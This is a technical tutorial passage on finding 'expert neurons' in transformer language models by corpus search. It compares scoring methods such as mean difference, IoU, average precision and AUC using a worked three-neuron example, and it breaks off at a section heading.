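# Finding expert neurons in transformer models by searching a corpus for highly activating sentences

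## Neurons, activations and the two directions of corpus search

Corpus search is a family of methods for finding what individual neurons in a language model respond to. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records each neuron's output, and looks for neurons whose output is high on text about one thing, such as birds or legal language, and low elsewhere. A neuron that passes a specified test for this pattern is called an expert neuron for that concept. The work is part of interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) lists several possible uses, including correcting a model's biases by adjusting the relevant neurons and shrinking a model by removing neurons that do little. Corpus search requires only a trained model and some text, with no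 further training.

### What a transformer does with a sentence

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) then processes each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) counts $8d^2$ feed-forward parameters per layer and $4d^2$ attention parameters, so the feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer. Most searches for expert neurons therefore include them.

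A feed-forward block consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function in between. Leaving out bias terms, Geva and colleagues write it as

$$FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

where $x$ is the vector of one token. Each row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ belongs to one neuron. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the token's vector points the same way as that row. The function $f$, the nonlinearity, is in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result, $a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$, is the activation of neuron $i$ at this token, and the activations of all the neurons together make up the block's hidden layer. The matrix $V$ gives each neuron an output vector $v_i$ of its own, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. So a neuron at zero adds nothing at that token, while a neuron with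 a high activation pushes the output strongly in one fixed direction.

Suppose each word in the sentence "The robin sang" is one token. A given neuron then has three activations, perhaps 0, 3.1 and 0.4 (invented numbers). The 3.1 is specific to "robin" in this sentence, since attention has already mixed some context into the vector. "Robin Hood" might give 0.2. In a model that predicts the next word, the context is only what comes before, so Geva and colleagues attach each activation to a prefix. "I love dogs" gives one value for "I", one for "I love" and one for the whole sentence. BERT-type models use context from both sides of a token, so "sang" can change the value at "robin".

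The model that Geva and colleagues studied has 16 layers with 4,096 hidden neurons each, or 65,536 in all. On a typical input, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons had activations above zero. A nonzero activation on a sentence about birds is therefore very weak evidence of what a neuron responds to, and its activations need to be compared across many inputs.

### Where to read a neuron

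Studies differ in which numbers inside the model they call neurons. Geva and colleagues use the hidden layer of the feed-forward block, after the ReLU. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) uses the outputs of four linear layers in every transformer block: an expanding layer and a projection back to the original width in the attention part, and the same pair in the feed-forward part. In GPT-2 Large, where $d$ is 1,280 and there are 36 blocks, this comes to 414,720 units, of which 184,320 are in the feed-forward hidden layers. Sajjad and colleagues use the word more broadly still, for one dimension of the output of any component, which gives 768 neurons for a layer of BERT base and 64 for one of its attention heads.

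The hidden layer can be read before or after the nonlinearity, and the choice matters more for some purposes than for others. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the list of texts with the highest activations is the same either way, as long as those activations are positive. Averages, however, can differ. A neuron with a value of −4 on ordinary sentences and −1 on sentences about birds separates the two well, but ReLU sets both values to zero. Suau and colleagues describe their units only as those of the linear layers, so it is unclear which value they used for the hidden layer. Many newer models also use gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two projections of the token's vector together and so add another place where the activation could be read.

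Some evidence suggests that the hidden layer is the better place to look. In GPT-2 Large, Suau and colleagues found good single-neuron detectors for about 3.5 times as many concepts in the feed-forward hidden layers as in the expanding attention layers, and for more than ten times as many as in the projection layers. A hidden layer has four times as many units as a projection layer, which explains part of the tenfold gap but probably not all of it.

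The choice of layers also affects how rare experts appear to be. Fifty units are 0.012 percent of all the units Suau and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Large, but they would be 0.027 percent of the feed-forward hidden neurons alone. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both counted the same layers.

### What makes a neuron an expert

Suau and colleagues define an expert unit as a neuron that can classify a concept with a given average precision, a score that is high when ranking sentences by the neuron's activation puts those that contain the concept first. They treat every neuron as a classifier for the concept, though none was trained as one, and check which neurons classify it well.

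Under this definition, whether a neuron counts as an expert for birds depends on the example sentences and on the score and threshold the researcher chooses. The definition covers only how well the neuron separates bird sentences from others. A neuron could separate them perfectly and still have almost no effect on what the model writes. If a neuron has only ranked highly, it is safer to call it a candidate until other checks have been done.

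The word "expert" has an unrelated meaning in mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. There, an expert is a sub-network, usually a complete feed-forward block with thousands of neurons, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of these experts. Designers build them in before training, and they may not specialise in subjects a person would recognise. An expert neuron is a single unit that a researcher picks out after training. A mixture-of-experts model can also contain expert neurons, since each sub-network has its own neurons. These neurons have no activation at tokens that the router sent elsewhere, so a researcher searching a corpus has to decide whether to count those tokens as zeros or leave them out.

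### From neuron to text, and from concept to neuron

Sajjad and colleagues sort methods for interpreting neurons into visualisation, corpus-based methods, probing (training a classifier on the activations and examining its weights), causation-based methods (changing or removing neurons, or attributing a prediction to them) and a miscellaneous group. Corpus-based methods collect statistics that link a neuron's activations to the presence of a concept in the text. These methods work in two directions.

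The activations used in corpus search can be pictured as a table with one row per neuron and one column per piece of text. Concept search starts from a neuron. The researcher sorts the columns by that neuron's activation, from highest to lowest, and works out what the top texts have in common. Neuron search starts from a concept. Each column has a label, such as "bird" or "no bird", and the researcher computes how well each row's values match the labels, then sorts the rows by that score.

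Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, built almost exactly this table. Their model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one token at a time. It had two halves trained on image captions, one to predict the picture and the other to predict the next word. The researchers stored every hidden unit's activation at every token of a set of captions, sorted each row, and looked at the top 20 contexts of three and of five words. One unit in the picture half had top contexts about home electronics ("all hanging on wires like"). A unit in the next-word half combined meaning with grammar, and its top contexts had a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "watches cars racing". The researchers explicitly assume that high activation indicates importance.

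These top-20 lists appear only in the preprint, although later accounts, including the survey by Sajjad and colleagues, credit them to the journal version, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017). The journal version ranks units by mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about the type of context, and shows the top five contexts for the highest-scoring units. This is arguably an improvement, because it leaves less room to choose units for looking tidy.

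Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, automated the work of reading a unit's top contexts and naming the pattern, which a person previously had to do. They studied convolutional networks that process text character by character. For each unit, they retrieved the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and used a parser to break them into phrases, words and parts of words. They then repeated each fragment ("the ball the ball the ball…") to make a synthetic sentence of average training-sentence length, ran these sentences through the network, and named the unit after the three fragments with the highest activation. For one unit, these were "legal", "law" and "legislative". They had also tried scoring fragments by how strongly they co-occurred with the top sentences, but that favoured long phrases because long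 phrases are rare.

As a check, Na and colleagues compared each unit's average activation on text with its three concepts against its average on training sentences without them. The gap was largest for repeated text, smaller for real sentences that contained a concept, and smallest for random sentences. The result for repeated text is close to circular, because the method had selected the concepts by that same activation. The larger gap for real sentences than for random ones is better evidence. Sajjad and colleagues also worry that a unit might be reacting to the repetition itself, because the repeated text is often ungrammatical.

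Neuron search came slightly later. Besides Suau and colleagues' average precision, the survey describes two scores. Mu and Andreas (2020) turn each neuron's activations into on-or-off values and measure how much "on" overlaps with the concept, while Antverg and Belinkov (2022) use average activation. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, put these methods into one notation. If $z(n,w)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $w$, each method is a function $R(n,C)$ that turns these activations into a score for neuron $n$ and concept $C$. The literature was still small when Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, searched the main conferences from 2018 to 2022 and selected seven papers about feed-forward neurons in transformers.

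The two directions have different limitations. Concept search needs no labels and can find patterns nobody thought to look for, but only if the corpus contains them. It is also slow when people read the sentences. Geva and colleagues, for example, examined 160 of their model's 65,536 neurons. Neuron search covers every neuron without any reading, but only for concepts that someone has collected examples of. It also always returns a ranking, so some neuron comes first for "bird" even if no single neuron in the model tracks birds. A top rank is therefore not enough to show that a neuron tracks the concept. Both directions handle neurons one at a time, so neither finds groups of neurons that represent a concept only in combination.

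### The procedure for one concept

In practice, the two directions work best together, because neuron search supplies candidates and concept search checks them. The steps below follow Suau and colleagues' search for "bird" in GPT-2 Large, except the seventh, which comes from concept search. Suau and colleagues used "bird" in the sense of a warm-blooded animal that lays eggs. They took this sense from WordNet, a lexical database that lists each word's meanings separately.

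1. Collect examples. Gather a positive set of sentences that contain the concept and a negative set that do not. Suau and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of each, from a dataset that marks the WordNet sense of one keyword per sentence. This step fixes what "bird" means for the rest of the search. If the negative set has no animals in it, a neuron for animals in general will score as well as a neuron for birds.

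2. Run the model. Feed in every sentence and record every neuron at every token. The choice of layers decides which neurons the search can find at all.

3. Pool. Turn each neuron's activations over a sentence into one number, here the maximum. This decides whether one strong token is enough to make a whole sentence count.

4. Score. Compare each neuron's pooled values with the labels, here by average precision. This decides what good separation means.

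5. Rank. Sort all 414,720 units by score. This decides which neurons get a closer look.

6. Cut. Keep the units above a score threshold, or a fixed number from the top. This decides how many candidates there are and, with a threshold, whether the model has any expert for birds.

7. Inspect. Sort a wider corpus by each candidate's activation and read the top of the list. This decides whether "bird" is the right name, or whether "animal", "wing" or "nature writing" would fit better.

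8. Intervene. Change the candidates' activations and watch the output. This decides whether the model uses them; with 60 units forced on, GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with an invasion of house sparrows.

The search takes little computing time. Suau and colleagues estimated that running BERT base, a smaller model, over the roughly 2.5 million sentences for all 1,641 of their concepts would take about six hours on one graphics processor, or 45 minutes on eight. Inspecting the results takes more effort because people have to do it. Geva and colleagues had graduate students read 25 prefixes for each of 160 neurons, 4,000 in total, and mark which patterns each prefix contained.

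## Scoring neurons: average activation and its alternatives

The scoring step turns a neuron's activations and the sentence labels into a single number. Researchers use several formulas, and the choice can change which neuron ranks first. The example here uses three neurons and eight sentences, four about birds and four about other things. The activations are invented, and each is already pooled to one value per sentence.

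| Neuron | Bird sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.20, 5.10, 5.00, 4.90 | 5.15, 5.05, 4.95, 4.85 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| C | 12, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 |

Neuron B is the best bird detector, since its activation is at least 0.7 on every bird sentence and at most 0.1 on any other sentence. Neuron A activates at about 5 on every sentence. Neuron C has one very large activation and is near zero on all other sentences.

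### The plain average

The simplest score is the neuron's average activation over the positive set $P$:

$$\mu_n^{+} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_n(x)$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on sentence $x$. Neuron A gets 5.05, C gets 3.05 and B gets 0.85, so the best detector comes last. Neuron A wins because it is high on all text, and the formula never looks at the text without birds.

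Real neurons differ in their ordinary activation level. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, notes that one neuron's level may be near 0 and another's near 3. If a researcher ranks neurons by plain average activation, those with a high ordinary level will appear near the top of the list for any concept. Searches for birds and for legal language would then return many of the same neurons, which is easy to check.

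A neuron's usual activation level doesn't affect concept search, which sorts texts for one neuron at a time. Adding 5 to all of a neuron's activations, for example, leaves the order of its texts unchanged. The usual level matters only when comparing different neurons.

### Subtracting the average on other text

The obvious repair is to subtract the neuron's average on the negative set:

$$\Delta_n = \mu_n^{+} - \mu_n^{-}$$

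This is the mean difference. Neuron A falls to 0.05 because its high activation level cancels out in the subtraction. Neuron B scores 0.80. Neuron C ranks first with 2.80, entirely because of its single activation of 12.

The score often goes by the name "probeless". It comes from Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, which later work usually cites by its 2022 conference date. They compared it with two rankings that required training a classifier, or probe, on the activations. Their examples were words, and their concepts were grammatical attributes such as number or tense, which can have more than two values. For each value $z$ of an attribute, they computed $q(z)$, the average activation of every neuron over all words with that value. The score is then

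$$r = \sum_{z,z'} \left| q(z) - q(z') \right|$$

computed separately for each neuron. With only two values, Antverg and Belinkov describe this as simply the difference in means, although the formula gives its absolute value. A neuron with a high score for tense has an average that changes with tense, but the score does not show which tense raises it.

Other researchers have used the same name for slightly different formulas. Fan and colleagues leave out the absolute value and compare the concept's words with all other words in the corpus. A neuron whose activation drops on the concept's words therefore ranks at the bottom of their list, while Antverg and Belinkov's formula could rank it near the top.

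Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, keep the absolute value but sum only the differences between one label and each of the others. With several labels, this score can be misleading. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on birds, 0 on fish and 4 on tools. The sum for "bird" is $|2-0| + |2-4| = 4$, which suggests a strong response. But if there are equally many fish and tool examples, their combined average is also 2, and the signed difference for birds is zero. No single activation threshold separates birds from both other groups. Lo and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by comparing tokens that have the chosen concept, such as location names, with all other tokens, which leaves only one difference. However, they define a concept neuron as one that activates strongly on the concept's tokens, and their score can also select neurons that activate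 less on those tokens than on others.

### Dividing by the neuron's spread

A mean difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. Wilam therefore restates each activation in units of the neuron's own variation:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary input. When a researcher subtracts one average of $z$ from another, $\mu_0$ cancels and the score becomes

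$$\frac{\mu_n^{+} - \mu_n^{-}}{\sigma_0}$$

A score of 2 means the neuron's average activation differs between the two sets by twice its ordinary spread. Wilam applied this score to a model that writes code, with concepts such as Python's "for" loop, and measured the ordinary spread on code generated without a target concept.

This kind of scaling matters most when a search covers several layers. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, so they repeat a recommendation to standardise activations before training probes. The raw mean difference has the same problem, because if one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, its neurons will probably take most of the top places. Lo and colleagues rank all of a model's neurons in one list without scaling, so their comparisons between layers may partly reflect differences in activation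 size.

In the three-neuron example, the four negative sentences can stand in for ordinary text. The spreads on those sentences are 0.11 for A and 0.05 for both B and C, which gives scores of 0.45, 16 and 56. Neuron C still comes first because its outlier is in the positive set and doesn't affect a spread measured on the negatives.

Measuring the spread within both sets would help. Using the square root of the average of the two variances as the denominator gives scores of 0.45 for A, 9.2 for B and 0.77 for C. The activation of 12 now increases the denominator as well as the numerator. This ratio is Cohen's $d$, and it takes hardly any more computation.

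Dividing by the spread $\sigma_0$ also creates a problem for neurons that are inactive on nearly all ordinary text. Their $\sigma_0$ is close to zero, so even a trivial response gets an enormous score. Wilam puts a lower limit on $\sigma_0$ and checks how much that limit changes the readings.

### Counting instead of averaging

Another way to contain outliers is to record only whether the neuron is on or off. Choose an activation threshold $\delta$ and count the neuron as on wherever its activation is above $\delta$. The overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), is

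$$\text{IoU}_n = \frac{\text{sentences where the neuron is on and the concept is present}}{\text{sentences where the neuron is on or the concept is present}}$$

In 2017, Bau and colleagues used intersection over union, a measure of overlap, to compare the units of image models with labelled objects in pictures. Mu and Andreas also applied it to a language task in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). For each neuron, they looked for the description that overlapped with it best, including descriptions built with AND, OR and NOT. Fan and colleagues reversed the procedure to rank neurons for a given concept, using words instead of sentences.

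With $\delta = 0.5$, neuron B scores 1.00, A scores 0.50 and C scores 0.25. C's activation of 12 now counts as one hit, the same as an activation of 0.6 would. A's score is less meaningful than it looks, because a neuron that is always on gets a score equal to the share of positive sentences, which is half here.

Setting a separate threshold for each neuron handles neurons that are always on. If each neuron counts as on for its three highest sentences, B gets 0.75, A gets 0.40 and C gets 0.17. B can't reach 1.00 because there are four bird sentences and it can be on for only three. In their image experiments, Mu and Andreas set the threshold so that each neuron was on for 0.5 percent of inputs. No neuron could then score above 0.10 for a concept present in 5 percent of inputs. This limit doesn't harm a ranking of neurons for one concept, since it is the same for all of them, but it makes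 scores for rare and common concepts hard to compare.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that zero is another possible threshold for ReLU neurons. That would be lenient, since a large share of a layer's neurons can be above zero on a typical input. It would also count B's two activations of 0.1 as fully on, which would lower B's overlap to 0.67.

Some scores compare how often the neuron is on. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), which takes a sparse approach to a model's representations, computes the difference in firing rates:

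$$\Delta P = P(\text{on} \mid \text{concept}) - P(\text{on} \mid \text{no concept})$$

It drops every unit whose $\Delta P$ is zero or negative and ranks the rest by average precision. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would remove neuron A, which is active everywhere, and keep B and C.

Where the labels form a set of alternatives, such as languages, a researcher can also ask how concentrated a neuron's activity is. Tang and colleagues introduced a score for this in 2024 under the name Language Activation Probability Entropy, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses it to find neurons specific to a language. The method measures how often a neuron is on in each language, rescales these rates so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result:

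$$H_n = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

where $p_\ell$ is the rescaled rate for language $\ell$. A low value means that the neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. If a neuron is on at 40 percent of the tokens in one language and 5 percent in each of two others, the rescaled rates are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.64 with natural logarithms, against 1.10 for a neuron that is equally active in all three. But rates of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 percent would also give 0.64, even though such a neuron is hardly ever on. *Language Arithmetics* therefore removes weakly active neurons first and then keeps the 1 to 5 percent with the lowest entropy.

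All of these counts treat higher activation as a stronger signal, which fails for the neuron that averaged 2 on birds, 0 on fish and 4 on tools. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the overlap within a band of activations between a lower limit $\tau_1$ and an upper limit $\tau_2$. A band from 1.5 to 2.5 might pick out the birds. But with enough bands to try, some will match a concept by chance.

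### Average precision

Suau and colleagues avoid an activation threshold altogether. For each neuron, they sort the sentences by its maximum activation, from highest to lowest, and check how close to the top the positive ones are. If $x_{(k)}$ is the sentence in place $k$, average precision is

$$\text{AP}_n = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{k \,:\, x_{(k)} \in P} \frac{\text{number of positives in places } 1 \text{ to } k}{k}$$

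Neuron A's bird sentences are in places 1, 3, 5 and 7. The precisions at those places are 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7, which average to an AP of 0.71. Neuron B has its bird sentences in the first four places, so every precision is 1 and its AP is 1.00. Neuron C has one bird sentence in first place and the other three in places 6, 7 and 8, below every sentence without birds. Its precisions are 1/1, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, so its AP is 0.57. AP therefore ranks B first and C last.

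A random ordering of four positive and four negative sentences has an average AP of 0.62, so C does slightly worse than chance and A only slightly better. Chance is this high because there are so few sentences. In a large dataset, it is close to the share of positives. With Suau and colleagues' range of 100 to 1,000 sentences of each kind, it could in principle be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91. The chance level is the same for all neurons ranked for one concept but can differ between concepts, so an AP of 0.9 can be impressive for one concept and unremarkable for another. ExpertLens (2025), which uses the same score to find neurons for everyday concepts such as "dog", treats an AP of 0.5 as a low level of expertise that is still above chance. That is right only if positives make up less than half of the examples.

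AP depends only on how a neuron's activations rank the sentences. Applying any strictly increasing function to the activations, such as adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, leaves AP unchanged, so we don't need to correct for level or spread. ReLU isn't strictly increasing, so it can change AP. The earlier neuron, with activations of −4 on ordinary sentences and −1 on bird sentences, has an AP of 1.00 before the ReLU. Afterwards, all its sentences are tied at zero and its AP is no better than chance.

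*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies Suau and colleagues' score to activations from before the nonlinearity, which avoids these ties. It also reads each neuron at the final token instead of taking the maximum over the sentence. Even one tie can change the AP. Neuron C's activation is 0.1 on two bird sentences, and software that treats tied sentences as a single step will report an AP of 0.59 instead of 0.57. With hundreds of sentences tied at zero, how ties are handled could matter much more.

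AP's weakness is that it ignores the size of activations. A neuron that activates at 0.0011 on every bird sentence and 0.0010 on everything else gets an AP of 1.00, the same as neuron B. It separates the sentences perfectly but contributes almost nothing to the block's output. The mean difference is therefore worth checking alongside AP.

### Means against ranks

The mean difference has a close relative that uses only order. Sort the sentences by activation and replace each activation by its rank, with 1 for the lowest. Then subtract the average rank of the negatives from the average rank of the positives. With $N$ sentences in total, the result is

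$$\bar{r}^{+} - \bar{r}^{-} = N\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

AUC, the area under the ROC curve (also written AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as a half. Whatever the share of positives, it is about 0.5 for a neuron that ranks sentences at random and 1 for a neuron that ranks every positive above every negative. It gives less weight than AP to the top of the list.

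Means and ranks can diverge widely. Neuron C has the largest mean difference of the three, but its average rank is lower on bird sentences than on other sentences.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on positives | **5.05** | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| Mean difference | 0.05 | 0.80 | **2.80** |
| Mean difference ÷ spread on negatives | 0.45 | 16 | **56** |
| Mean difference ÷ spread within both sets | 0.45 | **9.2** | 0.77 |
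| Overlap, neuron on above 0.5 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.25 |
| Average precision | 0.71 | **1.00** | 0.57 |
| AUC | 0.63 | **1.00** | 0.25 |

Neuron C is an extreme, constructed case. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much a similar choice matters in trained models, though he ranked tokens for a given neuron rather than neurons for a given concept. He placed each of 512 common tokens at the same position in multiple contexts and recorded the neuron's activation. He then listed the neuron's top eight tokens twice, once by their average activation across contexts and once by ranking the tokens within each context and averaging the ranks.

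In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, the two lists overlapped by 63 percent, compared with 1.5 percent expected by chance. In models that Oskin trained with bounded activations, the overlap was 75 to 79 percent. This fits the idea that occasional very large activations cause part of the disagreement, though the bounded models also differ from the baseline in other ways.

Some of the gap between means and ranks reflected in the 63 percent figure may be sampling noise. When Oskin recomputed a neuron's top eight from a fresh sample of contexts, it matched the original by 64 percent with eight contexts in each sample and by 86 percent with ninety-six. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Oskin also predicted each neuron's top tokens from its weights, and the predictions agreed with the measured top eight 52.4 percent of the time under averaging and 34.6 percent under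 ranking. In one of the bounded models, switching from averaging to ranking lowered this agreement by only 1.7 points.

Oskin did not rank neurons for a concept, so it is unknown whether neuron search is equally sensitive. It is probably at least somewhat sensitive, because an average over sentences can hide the same kind of outlier as an average over contexts.

Oskin doesn't consider either summary wrong. A neuron's contribution to the block's output is proportional to its activation, so one very large activation does have a large effect in that one case. But a neuron's name should hold in most contexts, and ranks are better suited to finding such a name. Neuron C may have a large effect on the model's output for one bird sentence, perhaps because of something else in that sentence, but "bird" would still be a bad name for it.

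### What the average has in its favour

The average fits how a feed-forward block works. For a hidden-layer neuron, the mean difference measures how much more of its output vector the neuron adds on bird text than on other text, which AP doesn't measure. An experiment by Antverg and Belinkov also gives the average some support. Changing the values of the top neurons in the mean-difference ranking affected the model's handling of the attribute more than changing those in the two probe-based rankings. However, they used the outputs of whole layers, so the result may not apply to feed-forward hidden neurons.

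Averages also take little memory to compute, because a program can add each activation to a running sum and then discard it. For the 414,720 units of GPT-2 Large, two sums per unit (one for each set) take about 3.3 megabytes at four bytes per number, however many sentences there are.

AP requires the complete ranking of sentences, so a straightforward implementation stores one value for each pair of neuron and sentence. For 1,500 sentences, about the average per concept in Suau and colleagues' dataset, that takes 414,720 × 1,500 × 4 bytes, or about 2.5 gigabytes. (Suau and colleagues also report 2.5 gigabytes, but for the table of AP scores, which has one number per neuron for each of 1,641 concepts.) A researcher can reuse that space for the next concept or work through one layer at a time, so AP is practical at this scale. With a million sentences, the same table would take up 1.7 terabytes.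 Storing a value for every token instead of a pooled value would multiply this again by the average number of tokens per sentence.

The advantage in speed is smaller. Antverg and Belinkov stress that their method needs only averaging and sorting, and Lo and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, but both papers compare it with methods that train a classifier. AP requires no training either, and all of these scores require running the model over the sentences, which Suau and colleagues report is the most demanding step.

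The spread can be a running total too, but the obvious approach of storing the sum of squares can lose precision for a neuron like A, with a high level and a small spread, because it ends by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Welford's method updates the mean $m$ and the sum of squared deviations $S$ with each new value $x_k$:

$$m_k = m_{k-1} + \frac{x_k - m_{k-1}}{k}, \qquad S_k = S_{k-1} + (x_k - m_{k-1})(x_k - m_k)$$

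The variance is then $S_k / k$. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, uses this method for every neuron. It also keeps a ten-bin histogram of each neuron's activations for each class. It stores raw activations only for three layers of particular interest and for 24 samples used to check the running totals.

Histograms like these could approximate AP and AUC without storing every value, but ten bins are coarse for this purpose. *FearCaut-Qwen* places bin edges at quantiles of the activations, so the whole top tenth may fall into one bin, and an expert neuron might respond to much less than a tenth of the text. In a related measurement, Oskin found that quantile bins gave fine detail where most activations were but little where the signal was, and the results did not improve steadily as he added bins.

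A two-pass search is probably the better compromise for a large corpus. The first pass keeps running totals for all neurons and selects several thousand by the difference between the two sets' mean activations, divided by the spread within the sets. The second pass stores values only for those neurons and computes their average precision (AP). For 5,000 neurons and 1,500 sentences, the stored values take 30 megabytes.

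### Neurons that go low on the concept

A hypothetical neuron D has activations of 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0 on the bird sentences and 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 on the others. It separates the two sets as well as B does, but in the opposite direction. Its mean difference is −0.80 and its AP is 0.37, the lowest possible with four sentences of each kind, so any search that keeps only the highest scores will miss it.

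Taking the absolute value of the mean difference lets the search find D again. For AUC, the same fix is to take the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses this version to match neurons with the features of a transcoder (a second network trained to imitate a feed-forward block), because a feature may correspond to either sign of a neuron. Subtracting AP from 1 doesn't give the AP of the sign-reversed neuron. For D, the subtraction gives 0.63, but reversing the sign of its activations gives an AP of 1.00. A two-sided search therefore has to compute AP twice, once for each sign.

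A low activation can mean two different things. In a ReLU model, it means that the neuron is silent and adds nothing to the output. In a model with gated feed-forward blocks, the activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then pushes the output in the reverse direction. The usual gated form is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron whose gate is wide open can still have a large negative activation. Oskin found that nearly half of the components that carry a prediction in gated models are negative at that point. Those components include attention channels as well as neurons, and carrying a prediction is different from detecting a concept, but it suggests that a one-sided search of such a model could miss a lot.

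*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) deals with this by treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate features. A search for high activations alone would have missed the negative side of one neuron in layer 14, which has an AUC of 1.000 for the attribute "size" and a description that mentions words such as "largest", "biggest" and "size".

Two-sided scores let in more false candidates. Neuron C's AP rises from 0.57 to 0.88 when the sign is reversed, because three of its bird sentences, at 0 and 0.1, are just below the others at 0.2 and 0.3. C would then rank above A as a neuron that signals birds by going low, based on differences of about 0.1. Neuron D could also be a false candidate. If the four sentences without birds were all about finance, D might simply be a finance neuron. A neuron that is active on a wide range of text and quiet only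 on birds would be more convincing.

Separate lists for high and low activation are best, because an absolute value discards the direction. Anyone who later wants to force the neuron on or off will need it. Pooling also has to match the direction, so a search for negative responses has to take the minimum over the sentence. If a gated neuron has activations of 0.2, −3.0 and 0.1 over the tokens of "The robin sang", the maximum is 0.2, and a score based on it doesn't reflect the response to "robin".

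## Searching by sentence and searching by word

Each score in the previous section uses one activation value per example, so a researcher first has to decide what an example is and which tokens its value comes from.

### What carries the label

In a sentence-level search, the label belongs to the whole sentence. If $a_n(x,t)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $t$ of sentence $x$, and the sentence has $T$ tokens, the neuron's value is

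$$a_n(x) = \text{pool}\big(a_n(x,1), \dots, a_n(x,T)\big)$$

where "pool" stands for a rule such as the mean or the maximum. In a word-level search, the label belongs to one word in one sentence, and the value comes only from that word's tokens. For a word that occupies tokens $s$ to $e$, it is

$$a_n(x,w) = \text{pool}\big(a_n(x,s), \dots, a_n(x,e)\big)$$

Most English words are a single token, so a word-level search usually doesn't need to pool activations across tokens. In a search for "bird", the sentence "The robin sang" is one positive example at sentence level, but at word level it gives one positive example ("robin") and two negative ones ("The" and "sang"). The model processes the full sentence in both cases.

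Word-level search suits concepts that a person could mark on individual words, such as parts of speech, verb tenses or names of countries. Sajjad and colleagues give the example "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", where every word has a part-of-speech tag and a semantic tag, and the semantic tag of "USA" marks it as a place. Sentence-level search suits topic, tone and toxicity. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, illustrate the difference with a woman who says "Well, that went well" after a fourth failed selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge. Single tokens carry "bridge" and "San Francisco", but the sarcasm comes from the sentence as a whole. (Their method uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features, but the same distinction applies to neurons.)

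Some sentence labels depend on a single word. If a researcher labels every sentence containing "green" as environmental, a sentence about a traffic light becomes a positive example. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) use this case in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* to explain why a keyword match is not enough, and they use three expert annotators for each sentence in their dataset. In their "bird" search, Suau and colleagues also label each sentence by one word, based on the keyword's meaning.

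Word-level search has the advantage that its positive and negative words can come from the same sentence. "Robin" and "sang" then share a topic and sentence length, so a neuron that is active throughout nature writing doesn't score well. But attention mixes context into each token's vector, so a real bird neuron can be active on "sang", which is labelled negative. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking negative tokens only from texts that lack the concept, but a neuron that responds to the topic could then score well again. Scoring the candidates against both kinds of negative would show which problem matters more.

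### Words split into several tokens

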